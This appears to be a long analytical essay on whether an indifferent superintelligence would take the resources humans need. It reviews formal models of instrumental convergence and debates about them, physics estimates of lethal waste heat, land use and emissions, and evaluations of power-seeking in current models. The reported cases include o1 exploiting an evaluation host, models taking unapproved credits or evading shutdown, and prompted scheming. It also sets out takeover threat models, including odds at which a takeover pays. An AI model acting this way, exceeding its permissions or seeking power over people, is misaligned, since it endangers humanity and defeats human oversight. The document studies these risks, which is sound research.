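The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. The Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and an AI might find it easier to work in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooling computers and collecting sunlight may be easier there. But that doesn't give the agent a reason to spare the Earth. A mining company with a rich deposit in one valley will also mine a poorer one in the next valley if it can profit from it.

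The Bit Universe gives a numerical example of this. Suppose the agent has a hundred times as many regions of its own, a hundred reading 0000 and a hundred reading 0011. It now scores 500 if it leaves *h* alone and 502 if it burns *h*. Burning the four human bits still gains it two points, even though the world outside *h* is a hundred times richer.

The agent in the model would take two more points even if it already had 500, though a person might not bother, because it has no better option and two points are better than none. If each extra 1 were worth less to it than the one before, the gain from burning *h* would shrink as the agent grew richer, and a smaller concern for humans would be enough to outweigh it. An agent with no concern at all would still burn *h* for any gain above zero, and would stop only if it had no use for anything more. The next section discusses whether real AI systems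 would have no use for more.

Abundant resources could at least delay when an AI takes what humans live on. An AI with a limited number of machines would probably send them to the richest deposits first. The model cannot show how long the delay would last, because only the final states count and the agent can add further steps without penalty.

The energy needed to take resources, by contrast, can protect people permanently. Suppose the agent has to use three units of energy to get into *h*, either to travel there or to overcome human defences. The four human bits then give it a net gain of only one unit, which is too little for an extra point, so its best score is 5 whether or not it burns *h*. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the results, includes this condition: the agent extracts resources from a region it is indifferent to provided that their usefulness outweighs what it gives up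 to extract them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yielded. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre contain about 100 million joules of chemical energy, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. They add that humans already extract a surplus from the same land. These figures show that the energy is worth having, but not what resources it would take to collect or what else the machines could have done in the meantime. The case for Net gain therefore needs physical and economic estimates that the model does not contain.

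### Agents that care about the region

An agent that cares about *h* may leave it alone, as the agent with a large enough bonus does. But the agents in the original Bit Universe care about 1s, so a high weight on *h* gives them a reason to change it.

Suppose that 0101 stands for a world that suits people, and that the agent now gives three points for each 1 in *h* and still gives one point for each 1 elsewhere. Its best strategy is to burn four of the outer 0s. It spends two of the four units of energy flipping the two 0s in *h* and the other two flipping the remaining outer 0s. The human region becomes 1111. The agent values this region most, yet it destroys the pattern people need. Similarly, a landowner who loves roses may dig up a wild meadow to plant them.

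Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the agent gives region *h* any weight above zero, any optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 there. The agent burns the other bits or turns them into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such a world is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because they are complicated and independent of the agent's.

Thorstad replies that the paper gives no reason why *h* should have a low weight. The designers presumably choose the weights, and he thinks they could easily make this one large. Resources that take little to move would then flow into the human region from the others, which is not obviously bad. The example confirms the direction of the flow, but it also shows that a large weight does not help people if the agent attaches it to the wrong feature of their world. A bonus for the pattern 0101 itself protected *h* earlier, so the designers would have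 to get the agent to value what people actually need. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is hard, but Thorstad points out that their theorems do not show that it is.

Thorstad suggests other ways to block catastrophic trade-offs. One is to cap the agent's utility. This would not be enough in the model, where everything is finite and every score is already capped. A cap helps only if the agent also has some concern that the gain must outweigh. He also suggests having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an action non-catastrophic, and ignore actions that fall below some threshold. An agent that did this reliably would spare people, but it would no longer choose by the simple sum of regional values that the theorems assume.

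He also objects more broadly that the theorems about indifferent agents are true but unsurprising. He writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans, for example, and grinds them to powder every morning. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that finding something useful is different from taking it no matter how much that harms others. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AIs would be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

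This is a fair objection to anyone who offers the theorems as evidence that AI will be dangerous, because the theorems assume a lack of concern and show what follows from it. They are a much better answer to Tipler, who thought abundance would keep people safe. Thorstad and the two MIRI researchers agree that an indifferent agent would take whatever was worth taking, but they disagree about how likely anyone is to build one.

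### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions are not independent, since physics has no sharp borders. This can make the danger worse, because an AI acting only outside *h* could still poison its air or block its sunlight. The connections between regions could also protect people. If the power stations outside *h* depended on technicians living inside it, ruining *h* would also lower the AI's score elsewhere.

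The agent in the model is also a perfect maximiser, meaning that it always finds the best strategy. The authors describe this as more or less assuming omniscience. A real system might overlook a way to gain from using the human region, or settle for a plan that was good enough. The authors expect that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates maximisation would also strip the region if it could work out how, but they say they cannot tell from their model when a limited agent would start doing so.

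The model has only one agent, so it includes no rival AIs. Humans are part of the state of *h* and cannot bargain, form alliances or make threats. The modeller can represent their resistance by making actions in *h* require more resources, but must then decide in advance how much more, which is what people who argue about the Power premise disagree on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their agent would trade with humans if trade brought in more than force, but that a sufficiently powerful agent would usually do better by force.

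The agent does not live in any of the regions. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a computer science student's guide to the paper, points out that the agent does not model itself as part of its environment. A real AI runs on computers in particular buildings, and a fight over the human region could destroy them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* says that its model could represent the agent's death only crudely, for example with a rule that the agent loses all useful actions once certain regions enter certain states.

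Tarsney objects that the model depends on substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, including the discrete regions and the particular rules by which resources produce more resources. It therefore gives only limited support to the claim that resources are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He instead uses decision trees and allows any ranking of the final outcomes. Suppose that more money, energy or computing power lets an agent make whichever outcome it prefers more likely. Then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose to have more. Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening up others. His result supports the premise of Use more broadly than the Bit Universe does, but it has no equivalent of the human region, so it cannot show what would happen to the people there.

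One reader of the *Walkthrough* objected to its description of instrumental convergence as proven. The reader wrote that mathematicians can prove that something happens in a toy model, but they still have to find out how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The reader did expect instrumental convergence to appear in a wide class of toy models, and thought we could learn something about the real world from that.

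## Would an AI want more resources without limit?

The agent in the Bit Universe always has a use for more energy, because it gains a point for every bit it turns into a 1. The premise of Use is that a superintelligence would similarly keep gaining from more resources. Hardly anyone doubts that such an AI could use some resources, but the argument depends on the gains continuing. If a few power stations were enough for everything it wanted, it could leave people their farmland, water and air.

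### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence generalises Omohundro's point about the chess robot. Bostrom wrote that some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals, thinking better and acquiring resources. An AI that runs a railway and an AI that looks for new antibiotics have different goals, but both need electricity, and neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off.

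The thesis covers what would help an agent achieve its goals, but leaves open how much the agent would need. Each of these two AIs might need a data centre, but it isn't obvious that either would need a continent.

### Goals that can be satisfied

A goal is satiable if, beyond some amount, more resources do not help to achieve it, and insatiable if more resources always help. Someone who wants to keep a small room at 20 degrees may need a two-kilowatt heater, and a second heater would not help. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gains from every extra tonne of steel, even if it already has a billion tonnes.

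With some insatiable goals, an AI that already has a lot gains very little from more resources. Suppose an AI with *r* units of resources achieves a fraction *r*/(*r* + 1) of what it wants. It gets 50% with one unit, 99% with 99 units and 99.9% with 999. More always helps, but the last 900 units add less than one percentage point. In the inequality *G* − *C* > *V*, the gain *G* from those units is so small that a modest cost, or a slight concern for people, would stop the AI from taking them.

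An AI whose goal can be fully met might still seek more resources if it doubts that it has met it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might build more and more machinery to check. But if it is already 99.9999% sure, further checking can gain it at most a millionth of what the goal is worth. It would keep checking only if it had to give up even less than that to do so and cared about nothing that the machinery would destroy.

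A goal can also be small in size but unlimited in time. An AI whose goal is to keep one room at 20 degrees forever has reason to stockpile fuel and spare heaters, and perhaps to guard the building against anyone who might knock it down.

### Minsky's example and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence* pairs Minsky's AI, which might use up the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with the paperclip maker, because both end up seeking all of the Earth's resources. Unlike the paperclip maker, which can always make another paperclip, Minsky's AI would be finished once it had a proof. But nobody knows beforehand how much computing a proof will take, and if the hypothesis had no proof, the search might never end.

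On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The task turned out to be bounded and did not require a planet covered in supercomputers. The computer check leaves so little doubt that an AI would gain almost nothing by confirming the answer again.

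Minsky's AI, however, has a proof as its final goal and enough power to take over the Earth. Claude worked on a problem with a mathematician inside a company, and could not have taken over the world's resources even if that had helped. The resulting proof therefore weakens the idea that a famously hard problem must need enormous resources, but it doesn't show what a dominant agent would do.

### Yudkowsky's reasons to expect an unlimited appetite

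In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky asks why we should expect at least one superintelligence to take all the sunlight, when every one of them might stop after a few gigawatts. His simplest answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that some people stop working after their first million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, do not.

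Yudkowsky also thinks that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. His example is a hacking exercise that OpenAI used to test its model o1. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a fault that let it control the system running the exercise, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without any humanlike passion. Someone could build a version that gave pawns away when it was sure of winning, but that would not be simpler.

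These examples are good evidence that AIs persist within a task, but much weaker evidence that they would seek resources beyond it. Stockfish contests every pawn but never tries to get a second computer, and it stops at checkmate. OpenAI's model used access that nobody meant to give it, but only to get the text. Companies also have reason to want an AI that stops, since a customer who asks for a tax return does not want it to buy a data centre. This argument is less reassuring when the job has no natural end, as when a firm deliberately gives its AI a goal that can never be fully met, such as to keep raising profits.

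Some people hope to avoid the problem with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome above a certain standard rather than looking for the best one. Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer might build a maximiser, which does look for the best outcome, because that may also meet the standard. Similarly, a lazy person might find that the laziest option was to create tireless genies to do all the work. A lazy AI could build a successor that was not lazy, or rewrite its own code to stop being lazy.

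A satisficer may do this, but nothing in its goal makes it prefer to. Doing the job itself may be just as acceptable and much easier, and a powerful maximiser might undo the result that satisfied the satisficer. Bostrom argues that an AI would also try to keep its final goals, which would give a lazy AI a reason not to rewrite itself. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, so designers cannot count on that protection. Yudkowsky is right that laziness alone is not a stable safeguard. An AI that runs thousands of projects might choose to build a maximiser for one of them, even if it rarely considered the idea.

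Yudkowsky's last reason is about the goals that training produces. He thinks a goal that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If an AI ends up valuing a hundred different things, then more energy would probably always help it achieve at least one of them a little better. That would be enough to make the AI want a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most or all of its light.

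If each of the hundred goals had an independent 1% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a 3% chance each, it would be about 95%. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes one way an AI could end up with an insatiable goal. People who design rewards often reward both what they want for its own sake and what merely helps them get it. In the paper's simple example, even a slight mixture of the two leads to severe misalignment. A company that rewarded its AI for finishing projects and for having money left over might produce an AI that valued money for its own sake.

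The calculation assumes that the hundred goals are independent, but the same training shapes all of them. All hundred may be limited, or many may be unlimited, depending on whether that training reliably produces limited goals. An unlimited goal also has to outweigh the others before the AI acts on it at their expense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. States also fear retaliation, which a sufficiently powerful AI would not, so the example supports the point about competing goals but is a weaker guide to what such an AI would do.

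### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad finds two claims inside Bostrom's thesis and says that the argument for catastrophe needs a third:

- **Goal Realization:** several things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

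Thorstad gives the example of a bank he would not rob. Money is useful to him, which illustrates Goal Realization, and he hopes to receive a salary every month, which illustrates Goal Pursuit. But few people who want a salary would rob a bank for more money, and even fewer want to rule the world. Each claim is much stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

The bank example does not refute Use, because Thorstad has a use for the bank's money. He leaves it alone because he cares about other people and the law, so his objection is to Lack of concern. A bank also needs locks even if almost everyone is like Thorstad, because one robber is enough to empty it. Yudkowsky could similarly argue that one superintelligence without such concern is enough to take what humans live on, but he would then have to explain why the others could not stop it.

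Thorstad also asks how badly misaligned an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh everything people lose. These correspond to a very small *V* and a very large *G* in the inequality. A very large *G* is easier to imagine if the AI's goal is insatiable, because a satiable goal limits how large *G* can become.

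Experiments have produced, on a small scale, an AI that overvalues a resource. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake, since language models can explain why it is a mistake. But knowing that people want the chests opened is different from wanting to open them, as a later section discusses.

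### What theorems about power can predict

Thorstad's main target is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The basic idea is to count options. Suppose an agent can shut itself down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If we assign four different values to these states at random, shutdown will be best in a quarter of cases, and staying on will be better in the rest. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

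Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the outside world has three, the best state lies in Dreamland in three quarters of cases, so by the same counting most agents would go there and stay. Anyone who replies that an intelligent agent would see these nine states as much the same, and so value them alike, is no longer relying on the count. Thorstad adds that the number of harmful things he could do to an old lady crossing the street hardly affects how likely he is to do one of them. A random shuffle leaves out how an agent came to have its values, which is what matters.

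Tarsney, who wrote partly in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, thinks there is some truth in the claim about power. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Most real choices widen this range in some directions and narrow it in others, so which option is better depends on the agent's goals.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. The table gives the probability of a good outcome for two agents, if each uses its power as well as it can.

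| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please needs to reach the one good outcome. Neither kind of power is better for both agents, so someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals could not predict which kind it would choose. Tarsney proves that every ranking of all possible positions by power has this problem.

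The problem largely disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every other kind, so no agent that maximises expected utility could do better without it. Whether the agent tries to get it still depends on the risk. Suppose an AI rates the best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. It expects a value of 0.6 if it leaves things as they are, and 0 if it tries to take over and fails. It should try if its chance of success is above 60%. If it expected 0.99 from leaving things as they are, it would need a chance above 99%.

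An AI that can fully satisfy its goal peacefully has little reason to risk a takeover. But if the power gap were so wide that a takeover could hardly fail, even a tiny gain could make it worthwhile, unless the AI cared about what people would lose. Tarsney thinks the fact that power is useful may be relatively little help in understanding AIs in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things they want.

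One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would give way to any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Land and sunlight are different, because an AI that covers a field with solar panels leaves no room for wheat.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses similar methods and gets a narrower result. He gives an agent random desires and asks which kinds of choice become more likely. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

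The bias towards leaving less to chance can be small. Suppose an agent chooses between one certain outcome and two fifty-fifty gambles, with five different outcomes in all, and we draw each outcome's value independently from the same bell curve. The certain outcome is the best choice about 37% of the time, and each gamble about 32%. The difference arises because a gamble's value is the average of two outcomes, so it is extremely high less often.

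Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Tarsney's strongest result assumes a resource that helps with every goal and requires no sacrifice. Gallow asks about choices in general, where getting a resource may mean giving up something else. Sharadin questions an earlier step in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous form of convergence.

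A theorem of this kind treats an AI's goals as random to represent our ignorance about what it will want. Developers do not choose goals at random, so we cannot use the theorem to estimate how likely they are to build an AI that wants resources without limit. We need evidence about the systems they build to estimate that.

### Whether current models take more than they need

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model had ten maintenance jobs to do in a row, such as finding and ending the process that used the most processing power. Each model repeated the sequence ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond what the job required. One category was resource acquisition, which included hoarding resources, exploring the network and collecting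 unnecessary data.

The judge flagged some kind of power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, and the average for resource acquisition was 0.87%. Human reviewers upheld 40 of its 51 overall verdicts of power-seeking. After this correction, the overall rates ranged from zero to 5.6% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started jobs that nobody had assigned to it yet, which Azarm and colleagues attribute more to hallucination than to strategy. When the researchers explicitly told the same model to acquire privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so the low rates are not simply due to the judge missing everything.

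The results partly support Yudkowsky's point about persistence. Models sought power in 8.7% of the tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of those they finished within five. Grok 4 Fast had a power-seeking rate of zero, but it usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never completed more than 43% of its tasks under any set of instructions. But Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, between 75% and 81%, and its corrected power-seeking rate was only about 1%. In this setting, a model could be persistent enough to do well without often taking more than it needed.

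In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of credits for its cloud computers, and the model can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), but that total also includes shortcuts such as evading a shutdown or keeping hidden notes. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

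The experiment also changed one condition at a time. When the approved method worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models used the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the approved method, this rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models were much more likely to take it if it helped with the task than if it did not. We would expect this from instrumental convergence, because the models responded to whether an action was useful.

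But the models did not seek resources without limit. In one of the blocked runs, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short. It broke a rule by transferring credits from the other team, but it took only the 500 that the task needed. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own research software, with opportunities to pursue instrumental goals (*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, 2026). The models did not scheme unprompted. When the prompts encouraged them to be more goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal, they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage. This is compatible with the Gemini results in *Instrumental Choices*, because a model there could take a forbidden shortcut openly, without scheming.

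An older experiment suggests that giving a model a satiable goal may not be enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. In another version, the models had to keep two quantities steady at once. They earned a point for each unit they consumed, but once the level was more than ten units from the target, they lost ten points for every unit of distance. Consuming too much was therefore a bad strategy even by the stated rewards.

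The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to push one quantity far past its target, sometimes neglecting the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say this resembled a runaway optimiser. They also suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions, which could produce ever larger numbers without any desire for more. Both models were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. It does show that an AI can understand a limited goal and still act as though it had no limit.

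These tests are evidence against the idea that any capable AI with a task will take far more than it needs whenever it can, but they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The models had short jobs and only small things to take, and Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that 25 turns per task may be too few for instrumental convergence to appear. They recommend tests that last for days or weeks, so that control could build up.

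Even longer tests would not offer a model anything like absolute power, and Tarsney expects the usefulness of power to predict most about an agent's behavior when absolute power is within reach. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an easygoing friend may seem to have no wish to rule the universe because nobody has ever offered it to him. A model that takes 500 credits when it needs 500 may not want more in general, or it may have stopped there only because its task required no more.

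## How the use of materials, energy and space could kill people

An AI that always had a use for more resources would build more mines, factories, power plants and computers. A large enough industry could kill people without attacking them, by depriving them of food, water, breathable air and a tolerable temperature. Physics largely determines how large that industry would have to be. How soon it reached that size would depend on how fast machines could build more machines, which nobody knows.

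Energy use is a convenient measure of an industry's size. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). It grew by 1.7% from the year before, and at that rate it would double every 41 years. If the starting figure is rounded to 20 terawatts, six doublings would bring it to 1,280 terawatts and ten to about 20,000.

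Growth could be much faster in an industrial expansion, where AIs build and run the mines, factories and power plants themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, then assumes that robots do all the work and that most of what they make is used to expand production. With the production methods of 2017, output could double about once a year, or closer to once every two years if the economy stopped using fossil fuels. Growth would be slower at first, because electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

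Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also guess that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. They think later doublings might take weeks or even days, because fruit fly populations can double in days. Binder's figure comes from real factories, though it assumes robots that can do every job. The fruit fly comparison is weaker evidence, because making more robots would also require building things like steelworks.

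### Land and food

Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so a square metre of solar panel that converts a fifth of it would yield about 23 watts on average. Supplying 320 terawatts, which is four doublings of today's energy use, would require about 14 million square kilometres of panels, nearly as much land as all the world's crops take up. Between seven and eight doublings, the panels would cover every continent.

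People could starve after four doublings or not until seven, depending on which land the AI used first. It might start in deserts, where the light is strong and there is little to clear, and it could float solar panels on the sea. Nuclear power would need far less land. But an indifferent AI would choose sites only by what they yielded and how hard they were to build on. It might take good farmland early, because that land is flat, close to water and already has roads.

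In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. Farming takes much more. Kleidon, in *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium*, estimates that humans already appropriate about 30 terawatts of the energy that plants store as they grow, nearly 40 times what human bodies use. An AI that wanted people alive could make their food in compact factories, but an indifferent one would have no reason to, and people who had lost their fields might lack the power or materials to do it themselves.

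### Chemical energy in living things

Plants and animals are also fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI might burn them to launch its space probes a little sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move too far away.

Burning all the living matter on Earth would release about 2 × 10²² joules, or something over 10⁸ joules for each square metre of land. *The Woody Planet* gives the mass of all living things as about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold about 450 billion, and burning dry plant matter releases roughly 40 million joules for each kilogram of carbon in it. The total would supply humanity's present energy use for more than 30 years. If energy use doubled six times, it would last six months, and after ten doublings, 11 days. It equals a little over a day of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 50 microseconds of the Sun's total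 output.

Living things could therefore be a useful fuel early in an expansion, but they would hardly matter later. Even then, the panel described above would produce 10⁸ joules of electricity from the same square metre in about 50 days, and it would keep producing. An AI would have more reason to clear a forest for the land than for the energy in the wood.

John Schramski and David Gattie, engineers at the University of Georgia, cite estimates that living things held about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon 2,000 years ago, and that people have since reduced this by almost half. Humanity survived this loss, and its population grew enormously over the same period. Schramski and Gattie warn that civilisation cannot survive if the destruction continues. Burning the remaining biomass would destroy the crops people eat.

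### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat directly, and a lorry turns the energy in its fuel into heat through its engine, brakes and tyres. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. If industry adds heat, Earth warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to work out how much energy a civilisation can use before its planet becomes uninhabitable. Let *Q* be the waste heat and *F* the sunlight that Earth absorbs, which is about 122,000 terawatts. Their formula for the warming is then

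Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1],

where *T*₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15°C. The fourth root appears because a body's radiation grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam assume that waste heat roughly equals energy use.

| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Time at 1.7% a year | Time if each doubling takes two years | Time if each doubling takes one year |
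|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01°C | now | now | now |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8°C | 250 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 6°C | 370 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11°C | 410 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 39°C | 490 years | 24 years | 12 years |

The warming figures follow from physics and would be the same whether humans or AIs ran the machines. The times are based on guesses about growth. The slowest time assumes that last year's growth rate continues for centuries, and the other two follow Binder's estimates without the slow start.

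Nine doublings correspond to about 6°C of warming, and Balbi and Lingam cite models in which rapid warming of that size causes ecosystems to collapse around the world. At about 12°C of warming, just over ten doublings, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At around 42°C of warming, the planet may enter a "moist greenhouse" state and gradually lose its water to space. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions boiling the oceans as one way that industrial expansion might kill everyone. In this simple model, the average surface temperature would reach 100°C between thirteen and fourteen doublings, long after people without shelter had died.

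The formula ignores winds, clouds and differences between regions, and it may somewhat underestimate warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a detailed simulation of future waste heat in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. An error of this size hardly changes the timing when growth is exponential, because even halving the heat from the AI's machines would delay each threshold by only one doubling time.

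The oceans would delay the warming more than that if growth were very fast. If energy use jumped to 10,000 terawatts overnight, the extra heat would take about four months to warm even the top 70 metres of the sea by one degree, and years to bring the whole surface close to its final temperature. If industry doubled every few weeks, it could grow far beyond the lethal size before anyone felt its full effect.

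The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity eventually adds three units of heat to the Earth for every unit of electricity. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If the ground reflected 30% of the light, and the panel reflected none and converted a fifth into electricity, the panel would add 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Switching from nuclear to solar power would therefore let electricity use double about once more for the same heating, but the panels would use up the land first. Panels in space that beamed their power down to Earth would add all of that power as heat.

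Machines tolerate heat better than people do. Davidson and Hadshar think that energy use on Earth could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before industry has to expand elsewhere. If the energy came from non-solar sources, a 1,000-fold rise would warm the planet by an estimated 11°C, and a 10,000-fold rise by nearly 80°C. They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight hitting Earth could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies. If those robots ran on nuclear power instead, their waste heat alone would warm Earth by nearly 6°C. An AI might accept that warming in order to run more robots, and would have to move its industry only when its equipment began to fail.

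An AI that wanted to protect people could offset the waste heat by putting mirrors in space to block some sunlight. It could also keep people in cooled shelters. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a very slight wish to keep humans alive might shelter them while it destroyed the biosphere outside.

### Changes to air and water

Greenhouse gases would become dangerous sooner than waste heat if the expansion ran on fossil fuels. Waste heat currently warms the Earth by about 0.04 watts per square metre, whereas the greenhouse gases humans have added warm it by 2.7. Binder thinks cheap oil would run out after a few doublings, but coal and gas could power growth for much longer, so damage to the climate would set the limit on burning them. That limit would restrain people, who have to live in the climate, but it would restrain an indifferent AI only if the damage interfered with its machines.

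Humanity emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Suppose that energy use doubled every year and the mix of fuels stayed as it is now. After eight doublings, the accumulated carbon dioxide would warm Earth by between 6 and 7°C, compared with 3°C from waste heat. If each doubling took two years, total emissions would reach the same level after only seven doublings, because fuel would burn for longer at each level of energy use. Slower growth would give people more years to respond, but an industry would have emitted more carbon dioxide by the time it reached any given size.

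Burning this much fuel would use only 1 to 2% of the oxygen in the air, so people would overheat long before they suffocated. Fresh water could run short earlier. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. After six doublings, removing all the waste heat this way would take about 17,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, more than four times what people now draw from rivers, lakes and wells. An AI could use seawater or air instead, but it might still use a river where one was closer.

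The amount of poison released is harder to estimate because it would depend on processes that nobody has invented yet. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder explains why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A factory that is soon scrapped produces more waste than one that lasts 40 years, and machines do not need clean air.

Christiano considers this kind of damage the most plausible way for industry to kill people as a side effect. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that climate damage from rapid industrialisation was "much more important than the dyson sphere". He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth liveable, which he guessed was closer to a month than a year. The post had emphasised the biosphere and the Sun, but the figures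 support Christiano's ranking, because heat and pollution become lethal after industry has doubled seven to ten times, when it would still use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

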